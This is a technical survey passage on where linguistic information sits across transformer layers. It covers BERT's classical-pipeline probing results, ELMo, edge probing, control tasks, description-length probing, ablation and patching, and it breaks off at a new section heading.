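# Layerwise Processing Stages in Language Models: BERT's Classical Pipeline and the Stages of Decoder Inference

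## Encoders, decoders and what it means to place a computation at a layer

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass a text through a stack of layers. The layers share one design, but each has its own learned weights, and engineers do not assign them tasks in advance. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, have asked whether training nevertheless leads lower layers to do one kind of work and higher layers another.

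Two lines of research support dividing a language model's layers into processing stages, but they describe different stages. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that BERT, a Google model, represents information about a sentence in the order that older language software computed it: parts of speech in the lower layers, then grammar, then which words refer to the same thing. They used edge probing, which trains small classifiers on the model's internal vectors. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed four stages of inference for GPT-type models, from joining word pieces to a final sharpening of the output, based partly on what goes wrong when a layer is removed.

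### From text to vectors and back

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are single tokens, while the tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model of that name with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. These can include word endings such as -ed, which the vocabulary lists as ##ed. The hash signs mark a piece that continues a word.

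Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers (768 in BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard versions, and 1,024 in BERT-large). This embedding is layer 0. The transformer layers follow it, with 12 in BERT-base, 24 in BERT-large and 96 in GPT-3.

Every layer has two parts. The attention part computes, for each position in the text, a weighted mix of information from the positions open to it. The MLP part (for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, drew out how much follows from the fact that both parts add their output to a running vector instead of replacing it. Write $x_\ell$ for the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for what attention and MLP contribute there. Then

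$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

and the vector at the top is the embedding plus everything the layers have added on the way. The name for this running sum is the residual stream. (The formula leaves out normalization, a rescaling step, as Elhage and colleagues mostly do.) Information that one layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. A vector at layer 20 may therefore still contain something from layer 3 that no layer in between has touched, which makes it hard to say where anything happens.

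After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. This model predicts from the current token alone, so it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A model needs attention to use information from tokens before the current one.

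### Encoder models and decoder models

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer with two stacks of layers, an encoder and a decoder. Every position in the encoder can attend to every other, while positions within the decoder can attend only to themselves and earlier positions. The decoder sets the attention scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero. Most later language models keep only one of the two stacks. BERT is an encoder, and the GPT and Llama families are decoders.

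Encoders and decoders need different training. A decoder learns to predict the next token at every position. This task would be trivial for an encoder, which already has access to the next token. Devlin and colleagues therefore trained BERT to predict the original tokens at a randomly chosen 15% of positions. They replaced 80% of these tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. They also trained BERT to judge whether one passage followed another in the source.

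In the sentence "Toronto lost its best pitcher," the word "pitcher" makes it likely that "Toronto" means the baseball team and not the city. Any layer of BERT can bring this clue to the position of "Toronto", but no layer of a decoder model can, because the vector there doesn't depend on later words. In a decoder model, the clue can only take effect at "pitcher" or later. BERT's last layers also have to support a prediction about the token at their own position, while a decoder model's last layers have to support a prediction about the next token. A finding about BERT's upper layers may well hold for a decoder model, but it needs a separate test, even at the same relative depth.

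### The classical pipeline

Before BERT, language software often analysed a sentence in separate steps, each using the output of the previous one. The table shows the usual steps applied to the same sentence.

| Task | What it labels | "Toronto lost its best pitcher." |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | The class of each word | "Toronto" proper noun, "lost" past-tense verb, "its" possessive pronoun, "best" adjective, "pitcher" noun |
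| Constituents | Which words form a phrase | "its best pitcher" is a noun phrase, "lost its best pitcher" a verb phrase |
| Dependencies | Which word hangs on which, and how | "Toronto" is the subject of "lost" and "pitcher" its object; "its" and "best" attach to "pitcher" |
| Entity type | What sort of thing a name stands for | "Toronto" is an organization (the team), not a place |
| Semantic roles | Who did what to whom | "Toronto" is the one who loses, "its best pitcher" the thing lost |
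| Coreference | Which expressions refer to the same thing | "its" refers to "Toronto" |

Parsing describes a sentence's grammatical structure, either as constituents or as dependencies. Tenney and colleagues give the traditional order as part-of-speech tagging, parsing, entity recognition, semantic roles and coreference. This order makes sense because a sentence is easier to parse once "lost" has been tagged as a verb. But later stages can also help earlier ones. The right entity type for "Toronto" depends on who lost what, which a strict pipeline works out only after it has assigned the type.

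Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, think it naive to suppose that the field simply used to work as a strict pipeline. The earliest work on machine translation did discuss separate stages for words, syntax and meaning, but its pioneers wanted each stage to leave as much ambiguity as possible for later stages, for both efficiency and accuracy. By this account, the strict version emerged only in the late 1970s and early 1980s, from logic-based language technology and from psychological research that pointed to separate modules in human sentence processing. Its proponents almost immediately began to qualify it as a convenient abstraction. When BERT leaves "Toronto" undecided until late in the stack, it departs from the flowchart but does roughly what the pioneers recommended.

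### Probes, ablations and two measures of a prediction

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors, with the model itself frozen, to predict a label. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives part-of-speech tags as an example of such a label. In the simplest, linear case, with $h_\ell$ for the vector at layer $\ell$, the probe computes

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

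where training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a label. One might train a probe on the layer-6 vectors of ten thousand tagged words and then check whether it labels the vector for "lost" as a verb. A high score means that the label is recoverable from the vectors. A low score is harder to interpret, because, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, either the information is absent or the probe is too simple to extract it.

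An ablation removes or replaces a component's output to see what changes. Lad and colleagues set a layer's whole contribution to zero, so the layer leaves the residual stream unchanged. For example, one can delete layer 5 of a 12-layer model this way and count how often the most probable next token stays the same. Other researchers replace a component's output with its average.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

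$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If a model gives two tokens a probability of one half each, the entropy is 1 bit, and if it gives one token all the probability, the entropy is 0. Low entropy is often used as a proxy for confidence, though a model can be confident and wrong.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

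Suppose an intact model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the same model without layer 5 splits it 75 to 25. The divergence of the ablated output from the intact one is then about 0.21 bits. Identical distributions give 0. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.19 bits, so their order matters.

### Four claims about layer k

The claim that a model handles entity types "at layer 6" could mean that a probe can read the type of "Toronto" from the layer-6 vector, or that layer 6 is the lowest layer where a probe can do so. It could also mean that the attention and MLP parts of layer 6 compute the type, or that the model uses the type in its computation from layer 6 onward. People easily confuse these meanings, and each takes a different experiment to test.

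A probe on layer 6 is the right tool for testing only whether a label can be read from that layer, provided that it has a baseline. Belinkov notes that probes extract a good deal even from networks with random weights, so raw accuracy means little without a comparison. A good score also doesn't single out layer 6, because the residual stream preserves what earlier layers put into it and the same label may be just as readable at layers 4 and 9.

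To find where a property first becomes readable, one has to compare probes across depths. Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much the score rose at each step. The answer depends on the probe. BERT computes all its vectors from the input tokens, so in the information-theoretic sense no layer can add information about the sentence that was not already in the input. Depth changes where the information sits and how easily a limited classifier can extract it. The answer also depends on which cases one counts. In Tenney and colleagues' data, probes already had 89% of the part-of-speech tags right at layer 0, before the model had used any context, so a claim about the layer at which BERT resolves parts of speech is mostly about the other 11%.

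A jump in the probe score between layers 5 and 6 suggests that layer 6 computes the property, but attention moves information between positions, so layer 6 may only have copied to "Toronto" something that lower layers had computed at "pitcher". To distinguish these explanations, one can remove the attention or the MLP from layer 6 and test whether the property still appears above it, or change particular inputs to the layer and see which of them matter. Deleting the whole layer and measuring the change in the final prediction shows how much the output depends on the layer, but not which property is responsible.

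Even a well-aimed ablation can be misleading. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a component's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (the operation it performs). They cite work in which researchers removed attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part, and later components partly compensated, by an amount that varied with the input. A component can therefore be important even if removing it has only a small effect. They recommend first stating the supposed operation, then deriving which quantities should change and which should stay the same.

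A probe score cannot show whether a model uses a property, because that depends on how the property affects the model's output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this with pre-transformer sentence encoders trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every main verb in the training data was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes on one of these encoders still recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% after training on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Testing use requires changing the information itself, as in amnesic probing, where researchers delete what the probe found and observe the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) restates two conditions for such interventions, that they remove the target property completely and that they leave unrelated information intact.

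Another method is patching, which inserts activations from one run of the model into another. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, applied it to Llama-3.3-70B, a decoder with 80 layers. The model played both speakers in research-planning dialogues. The speakers ranged from high-school student to professor and never stated their credentials. Probes recovered the partner's level of expertise best at layer 8, with an accuracy of 0.79 where chance is 0.25, and did little better than chance by layer 40. For patching, Okamoto and Sarti took the difference in activations between two dialogues with different expertise levels, added it at a chosen layer, and measured how much of that difference appeared at the last layer, on a scale where 1 is full transfer. By contrast with probing, transfer was only 0.01 at layer 8 but rose to 0.86 at layer 36.

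Some of that rise may come from the set-up. A late patch has fewer layers left to dilute it, and the probe was placed at a depth where expertise was barely readable. Random patches of the same size showed no comparable rise, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. The next-token predictions are probably better evidence. Late patches changed about one in three of the five most probable tokens, while patches at layer 8 changed almost none. These results come from only one model and 28 synthetic dialogues.

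The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from the tokens that covered the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the answer, although probes recovered little of the count from them. Patching alone could not show whether those middle-layer vectors contributed the count itself, in a form the probe missed, or an intermediate signal used to compute it.

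## 2018–2019: the claim that BERT's layers follow the classical pipeline

Before BERT, researchers had found different linguistic information at different depths of a language model. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, a system that gives each word a vector that depends on the words around it. ELMo uses recurrent networks instead of transformer layers. These networks process a text one word at a time and carry a running state forward. One runs from left to right and learns to predict the next word, while the other runs from right to left and learns to predict the previous one. Each network has two layers, and ELMo joins the two networks' vectors for each word.

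Peters and colleagues tested the layers separately. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 97.3% accuracy at the first layer and 96.8% at the second. The second layer was better at distinguishing word senses, such as whether "play" means a theatre piece or a move in a baseball game, scoring 69.0 against the first layer's 67.4. These gaps are small, but CoVe, a two-layer recurrent network trained to translate, showed the same pattern on both tasks.

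Because the layers differed, ELMo lets each task draw on all of them. The vector that a task receives for word $i$ is a weighted sum over layers:

$$v_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell \, h_i^{(\ell)}$$

The mixing weights $s_\ell$ are positive and sum to 1, and $\gamma$ scales the weighted sum. Both are learned jointly with the task's classifier. Later studies of BERT used such weights to estimate which layers contain the information a task uses.

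The same group then asked whether the pattern depended on the type of network. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) compared a four-layer recurrent network, a six-layer transformer and a 16-layer convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words through fixed-width filters. Part-of-speech probes did best at the lowest layer of the recurrent network, the second of the transformer and the third of the convolutional network. Constituent probes did best at the same layers or higher.

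They tested coreference without training a probe, by comparing a pronoun's vector with the vectors of earlier nouns that matched the pronoun in number and choosing the most similar noun. On 904 sentences, this picked the right noun 52% to 57% of the time at each network's best layer, which was near the top. Choosing the first matching noun in the sentence was right 47% of the time, and a dedicated coreference system was right 64% of the time.

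Part of the pipeline order was therefore visible in three unrelated designs before anyone probed BERT. The transformer in this comparison was in effect two decoder models running in opposite directions, although the probes received the vectors from both directions together. Peters and colleagues explained the order by how much context each task needs. Tasks about phrases need more context than tasks about single words, and coreference usually needs more still. That explanation is partly about the distance between words, and critics of the BERT results later returned to it.

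### Edge probing

To compare many tasks, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, converted eight of them into a common labelling format called edge probing, which lets one probe design handle them all. The probe receives one or two marked spans of text and chooses a label. For semantic roles in "Toronto lost its best pitcher," the spans could be "lost" and "its best pitcher," and the label would mark the second as the thing lost. Entity typing needs only one span. Because the spans are already marked, the probe does not have to find the phrase or name, which was a hard part of the older tasks.

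Only the vectors inside the marked spans reach the probe. If it labels "Toronto" as a team, the clue from "pitcher" must already be present in the vector at "Toronto." The probe shrinks each vector to 256 numbers, takes a learned weighted average within each span to get $r_1$ and $r_2$, and passes both through a small MLP:

$$P(\text{label } k) = \sigma\big(W\,\mathrm{MLP}([r_1; r_2]) + b\big)_k$$

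The function $\sigma$ turns each score into a probability between 0 and 1, separately for every label.

The table gives the results for BERT-large. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the probe finds. The layer 0 column comes from a probe that had only the word-piece embeddings, with no context.

| Task | Spans | Possible labels | F1, layer 0 only | F1, all layers mixed |
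|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 1 | 48 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | 1 | 30 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | 2 | 49 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entity type | 1 | 18 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | 2 | 66 | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | 2 | 2 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Proto-roles (first of two datasets) | 2 | 18 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Relations | 2 | 19 | 56.2 | 82.4 |

Proto-role labeling and relation classification were not steps of the classical pipeline. A proto-role is a property of a participant in an event, such as whether the person who pushed someone was aware of doing so. Relation classification is the task of identifying how two nouns are connected, such as by cause and effect.

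Context adds 26 points on relations but less than 5 on entity types, which can usually be identified from the name alone. A large gain can come from simple cues. With ELMo, the researchers recovered more than 70% of the gain on relations by giving the context-free probe an unordered list of the sentence's words, since a word like "caused" reveals the relation. They also built a probe that used two neighbouring words on each side but no language model. Averaged over all tasks, it closed 79% of the gap between the context-free probe and full ELMo. It fell further short of full ELMo on coreference and proto-roles, so much of what ELMo contributed on syntax was local, while its contribution on the more semantic tasks depended more on distant words.

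The probe scored 80.1 on constituents when it received only BERT-large's top layer and the embeddings, and 87.0 when it received a learned mixture of all layers. Some information useful for parsing was evidently easier to extract from layers below the top.

### Two ways to average over layers

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick, who had all worked on the edge-probing suite, applied its eight tasks to frozen copies of BERT-base and BERT-large. They summarized each task's position among the layers with two numbers.

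The centre of gravity comes from a single probe with access to every layer. After training, one takes the probe's mixing weights and computes the average layer number:

$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\ell$$

The expected layer comes from the series of cumulative probes. If $F_\ell$ is the score of the probe that can mix layers 0 to $\ell$, the gain from adding layer $\ell$ is $\Delta_\ell = F_\ell - F_{\ell-1}$, and

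$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

The sums start at layer 1, so they leave out cases the probe already gets right from the embeddings. Cases it never gets right have no effect either. The expected layer is roughly the average depth at which the probe starts getting the remaining cases right. This is approximate because F1 is not a simple count of correct cases and adding a layer can also lower the score.

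An invented model with four layers shows how the two numbers work.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the cumulative probe | 60 | 80 | 86 | 88 | 90 |
| Gain | | 20 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Mixing weight in the full probe | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The gains add up to 30, and the expected layer is

$$\frac{1 \cdot 20 + 2 \cdot 6 + 3 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot 2}{30} = \frac{46}{30} \approx 1.53$$

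The centre of gravity is

$$0 \cdot 0.05 + 1 \cdot 0.15 + 2 \cdot 0.2 + 3 \cdot 0.4 + 4 \cdot 0.2 = 2.55$$

The same task therefore sits near the bottom of the stack by one measure and above the middle by the other. Both results can hold because a probe can label most cases correctly once it has access to layer 1, which keeps the expected layer low. But a probe that can use every layer may do best with vectors from higher layers, where it can also label the hard cases or more easily separate the label from other information.

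Each measure also has a weakness. The expected layer depends on the layer-0 score. If that score were 79 instead of 60, the gains would be 1, 6, 2 and 2, and the expected layer would rise to 2.45, even though the probes at layers 1 to 4 performed exactly as before. The mixing weights multiply vectors whose typical length can differ between layers, so a layer with long vectors contributes more to the sum than its weight suggests.

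Tenney and colleagues also measured how concentrated each task was, using the KL divergence between its profile and a uniform distribution over the layers. In the invented model, the divergence is about 0.62 bits for the gains, most of which fall on one layer, and about 0.24 bits for the mixing weights, which are spread more evenly.

### What the probes found in BERT

In the results section, Tenney and colleagues give the order as parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference, and describe the trend as consistent across both measures. This list omits entity recognition, which the paper's abstract places between parsing and semantic roles, as in the classical pipeline. Their differently worded abstract on Google's research site also omits it.

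Entities are hard to place in the order. Adding layer 1 identified many of the entity types that the embeddings alone had not, but small gains continued far up the stack, and the mixing weights were only weakly concentrated in the higher layers. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the late gains may come from fine distinctions, such as telling an organization from a place with a government. Since the name alone gives the right type in most cases, the position of entities is inferred from a few points of F1, which makes it the least secure part of the claim that BERT follows the classical order.

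Information for syntactic tasks was concentrated in a few layers, while information for semantic tasks was spread over most of the network. For proto-roles and relations, the mixing weights were close to even, and scores kept rising through nearly all layers. "BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" leaves open whether BERT lacks a suitable representation for these tasks or whether semantic information is harder to localize in any model. The average layer, or centre of gravity, is a poor summary of such tasks. In BERT-large, perfectly even weights over layers 0 to 24 give a centre of gravity of 12 for any task, so a value near 12 doesn't show that the task relies mainly on the middle layers.

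The two measures also disagreed about depth, much as in the invented example. In BERT-large, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow statistics, which are enough to guess many labels, so that only the harder cases need later layers. When a task's weights were strongly concentrated, the largest ones fell at or just above the last layers that still improved the score. The paper is therefore much stronger evidence for an order of tasks than for any claim that BERT parses at a particular layer.

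BERT-base showed the same general order, and tasks sat at about the same relative positions in its 12 layers as in the 24 of BERT-large. The paper calls this a "stretching effect." Training seems to have spread the same progression over whatever depth was available. If tagging and parsing took a fixed number of layers, BERT-large should have finished them in the lower part of its stack and had the rest free for other work.

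### "He smoked Toronto"

An order that holds on average may not hold for every sentence, so Tenney and colleagues followed individual sentences through the layers by recording the label that each cumulative probe predicted. Most words were not useful for this because there was nothing left to resolve. For example, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0. The researchers therefore searched for ambiguous cases.

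One example sentence began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits." The conference poster by Tenney and colleagues reports that by layer 2 or 3, the probe for semantic roles had identified "toronto" as the thing acted on. The entity probe at first rated it more likely to be a place, then shifted to an organization between layers 3 and 7. Tenney and colleagues think the role helped to correct the entity type, because "smoked" in the playoffs describes beating a team. This would reverse the pipeline's order, in which entity types come before semantic roles.

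In the other example, "china today blacked out a cnn interview," the phrase "china today" names a television network. The part-of-speech probe changed its label for "today" from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, the entity probe switched its label from date to organization in layers 4 and 5, and the role probe began to label the phrase as the one doing the blacking out in layers 6 to 9. Here the revisions run in roughly the classical order.

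These cases show that a label can change after a supposedly later label has settled, but not that one change caused the other. The role probe and the entity probe are separate classifiers, and attention could have brought information from "playoffs" and "hits" to the position of "toronto", settling the entity type without using the semantic role. The sentences were also chosen for their ambiguity, so they don't show how often BERT departs from the usual order.

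Tenney and colleagues acknowledged such limits. They called the work exploratory, noted that it covered only one encoder, and recommended combining probes with tests of behaviour, since probes alone do not show how a model uses the information they find. The paper's title suggests a stronger conclusion than its own account of the evidence does. Research on probes and datasets tested that evidence over the next few years.

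### Ten sentence-level tasks

At the same conference, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, reported a similar progression using a different method. Working mainly with BERT-base, they trained a separate probe at each layer on the vector of the special token that starts every BERT input, rather than on marked spans. They used ten tasks from an existing collection, which groups them into surface, syntactic and semantic tasks.

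| Task | Group | Best layer | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 3 | 96.2 |
| Which words the sentence contains | Surface | 4 | 69.8 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | Syntactic | 6 | 41.3 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | Syntactic | 7 | 84.1 |
| Disturbed word order | Syntactic | 9 | 87.0 |
| Tense of the main clause | Semantic | 9 | 90.0 |
| Number of the subject | Semantic | 6 | 88.1 |
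| Number of the direct object | Semantic | 7 | 82.2 |
| A randomly replaced noun or verb | Semantic | 12 | 65.2 |
| Two swapped clauses | Semantic | 9 | 78.7 |

Jawahar and colleagues summarize this as surface information at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Their results separate surface tasks from the rest much more clearly than they separate syntax from semantics. Accuracy on sentence length, a surface task, falls from 96.2 at layer 3 to 69.5 at layer 12, far below what the same probe achieves on a BERT with random weights. But accuracy on detecting disturbed word order, which they class as syntactic, peaks at layer 9, after accuracy on the number of the subject peaks at layer 6. They class subject number as semantic, though many would call it syntactic.

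Some of the peaks are also very flat. The score for tense stays between 89.5 and 90.0 from layer 5 to layer 12, so it means little that layer 9 scores highest. Some peaks also move if the layers are ranked by their improvement over the randomly weighted BERT instead of by raw score. The peak for the subject's number moves from layer 6 to layer 9, and the peak for the object's number moves from layer 7 to layer 1.

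Their test of subject–verb agreement is more informative about depth. The probe had to predict from a masked verb's vector whether the verb should be singular or plural. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table," the singular noun "cabinet" comes between the plural subject and its verb, and could mislead a model that relies on the nearest noun. With no such nouns, the probe scored 90.9 at layer 1 and 95.7 at layer 8. With four, it scored 20.0 at layer 1, 45.5 at layer 8 and 48.9 at layer 9.

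The same grammatical property thus becomes readable at very different depths depending on how hard the sentence is. This fits Tenney and colleagues' explanation for their early gains. It also complicates any ranking of whole tasks, because a task tested mostly on easy cases will appear to belong to lower layers than the same task tested on hard ones.

Results on phrases are another reason for caution. When Jawahar and colleagues grouped the vectors of short phrases by similarity, without training a probe, the groups matched the phrase types best at layer 1 and steadily worse up to layer 8. Yet the sequence of a sentence's top-level phrases was easiest to read at layer 7. Both results concern constituents, but a short phrase like "to demonstrate" is recognizable from its own words, while the outline of a whole sentence requires BERT to combine information from across the sentence in one vector.

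### Phases in question-answering models

The studies so far probed BERT as originally trained. In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019) looked at versions they had trained further to answer questions about a passage. They reduced the token vectors at each layer to two dimensions, plotted them, and looked at which tokens lay close together. They also trained edge probes on single layers.

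One passage says, among other facts, that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of cats, and the question is what Emily is afraid of. In the early layers, tokens grouped by topic, much as they do in ordinary word embeddings. In the middle layers, "Emily" moved close to "wolf" because the passage connects them. In later layers, the question's tokens lay near the sentence about wolves and cats. In the last layers, "cats" stood apart from the other tokens. Van Aken and colleagues describe these four phases as semantic clustering, connecting entities with mentions and attributes, matching the question with supporting facts, and extracting the answer.

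Their abstract relates the phases to "traditional pipeline tasks," but the phases mostly differ from the classical sequence, which runs from part of speech to coreference. That sequence has no step for matching the question with relevant facts. The matching phase resembles a step in older question-answering systems, which filtered a text by its similarity to the question. The phases overlap with the classical order in the middle of the stack, where the edge probes recovered entity types earlier than coreference and relations. The probes for supporting facts did best in the highest layers.

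The further training hardly changed the scores for entities, coreference and relations in most layers. In BERT-large trained on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts, the scores dropped in the last layers. This suggests that the upper layers had lost some general linguistic information to make room for the answer. Peters and colleagues had similarly found that the top layers of their models specialized in predicting words. The content of the highest layers seems to depend heavily on the output the model is trained to produce, which a fixed sequence of linguistic tasks doesn't account for.

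The evidence for the phases is weaker than the probe scores. The phases come from plots of selected examples, have no numerical boundaries and, as van Aken and colleagues point out, can overlap. They also did not always appear. When the model was unsure and its answer was far off, the tokens mostly stayed in one cluster across the layers.

The same researchers briefly examined the smallest GPT-2, a decoder model, without training probes on it. On the question about Emily, its last layer set apart the question, the fact about wolves and cats, and an irrelevant sentence about sheep, but it did not separate the answer, "cats", from neighbouring words. GPT-2 still answered 99.9% of the questions in this artificial dataset correctly, against 93.4% for BERT. A transformer can evidently answer correctly without forming a separate cluster for the answer.

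## 2019–2022: what a layer's probe score does and does not show

The early studies trained their probes on labeled data, and a large probe may learn much of the task from the labels itself. If it does so more easily at some layers than at others, the differences in score between layers partly reflect the probe rather than the model. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers proposed several alternatives to plain accuracy, and the best layer for a task often changed with the measure.

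### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags from a standard English corpus. Each word kept its tag in every sentence, so "pitcher" might always be labeled a preposition. A probe can succeed at this control task only by recognizing each word from its vector and memorizing the word's label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

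On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units got 97.3% of the real tags right and 92.8% of the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP's high score on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, since the probe does almost as well on random tags, which ELMo cannot have learned. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity. The edge probes of Tenney and colleagues also contained an MLP, so the same concern applies.

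Measuring selectivity also changed how ELMo's two layers compared. The table gives the linear probe's results, with an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings as a baseline.

| | Untrained network | ELMo layer 1 | ELMo layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real tags | 96.3 | 97.2 | 96.6 |
| Accuracy, random tags | 75.7 | 71.2 | 65.2 |
| Selectivity | 20.6 | 26.0 | 31.4 |

Part-of-speech probes are most accurate on layer 1 and barely beat the untrained network on layer 2, but their selectivity is clearly highest on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 get some of their accuracy from the word's identity, which is a strong clue to its part of speech and is harder to recover from layer 2. Layer 2's lead in selectivity comes entirely from lower accuracy on random tags, so it doesn't show that parts of speech are easier to read from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang leave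 open which layer represents them better.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that selectivity penalizes memorization, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language. The control task also removes ambiguity, because it gives a word like "love" one fixed tag, always noun or always verb. The method proposed in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which obtains labels by prompting the model, scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the premise that a model's vectors cannot help predict random labels. They can if each label depends only on the word and the vector identifies the word.

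When selectivity is low, it is therefore unclear what produced a good score, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* interprets low selectivity the same way. Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. For instance, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels by position in a chain of reasoning instead of by word.

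### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the model's vectors, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the vectors, a short message is enough.

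In online coding, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block uses a code that treats all $K$ labels as equally likely. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block, after which they retrain on the larger set. The total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

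where $x$ stands for the vectors, $y$ for the labels, $t_1, \dots, t_S$ for the points at which the blocks end, and $p_{\theta_i}$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Each label costs few bits if the probe already gives it a high probability.

With 100 words and four possible labels, encoding the first 10 labels takes 2 bits each, or 20 bits. If the probe trained on them encodes the next 30 labels at an average of 1 bit each, and the retrained probe encodes the last 60 at half a bit each, the total is 20 + 30 + 30 = 80 bits. At another layer, the probe might learn more slowly and use 1.8 bits per label for the middle 30, but still reach half a bit per label for the last 60. The total would then be 104 bits, although the final probes predict equally well.

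Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's two tasks, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers.

| | ELMo layer 0 | ELMo layer 1 | ELMo layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real tags | 93.7 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Accuracy, random tags | 96.3 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| Selectivity | −2.6 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Code length, real tags (thousand bits) | 173 | 96 | 115 |
| Code length, random tags (thousand bits) | 302 | 515 | 717 |

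At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but it needed much more training data to learn the random tags, and encoding them took almost twice as many bits. For the real tags, layer 1 had the shortest code and layer 2 had the highest selectivity, so the two corrections to accuracy give different best layers. Description length seems the better guide to where parts of speech are easiest to learn, because it does not depend on the random tags.

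Code length was also more stable than accuracy. With one random seed for the probe's training, accuracy was higher for layer 1 than for layer 2 (97.48% to 97.31%), and with another it was lower (97.38% to 97.48%). The layers' code lengths stayed well apart across all five seeds. Voita and Titov got the same ranking with a second method, variational coding, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as the labels.

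They then ran seven of the edge-probing tasks on ELMo. Under variational coding, layer 1 had the shortest code for all seven, including coreference, although accuracy on entity types and relations was higher at layer 2. Under online coding, layer 2 had slightly shorter codes for those two tasks. Two layers are too few to test the whole pipeline order, but even the modest separation that accuracy suggests nearly disappears when measured by code length.

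### No layer adds information

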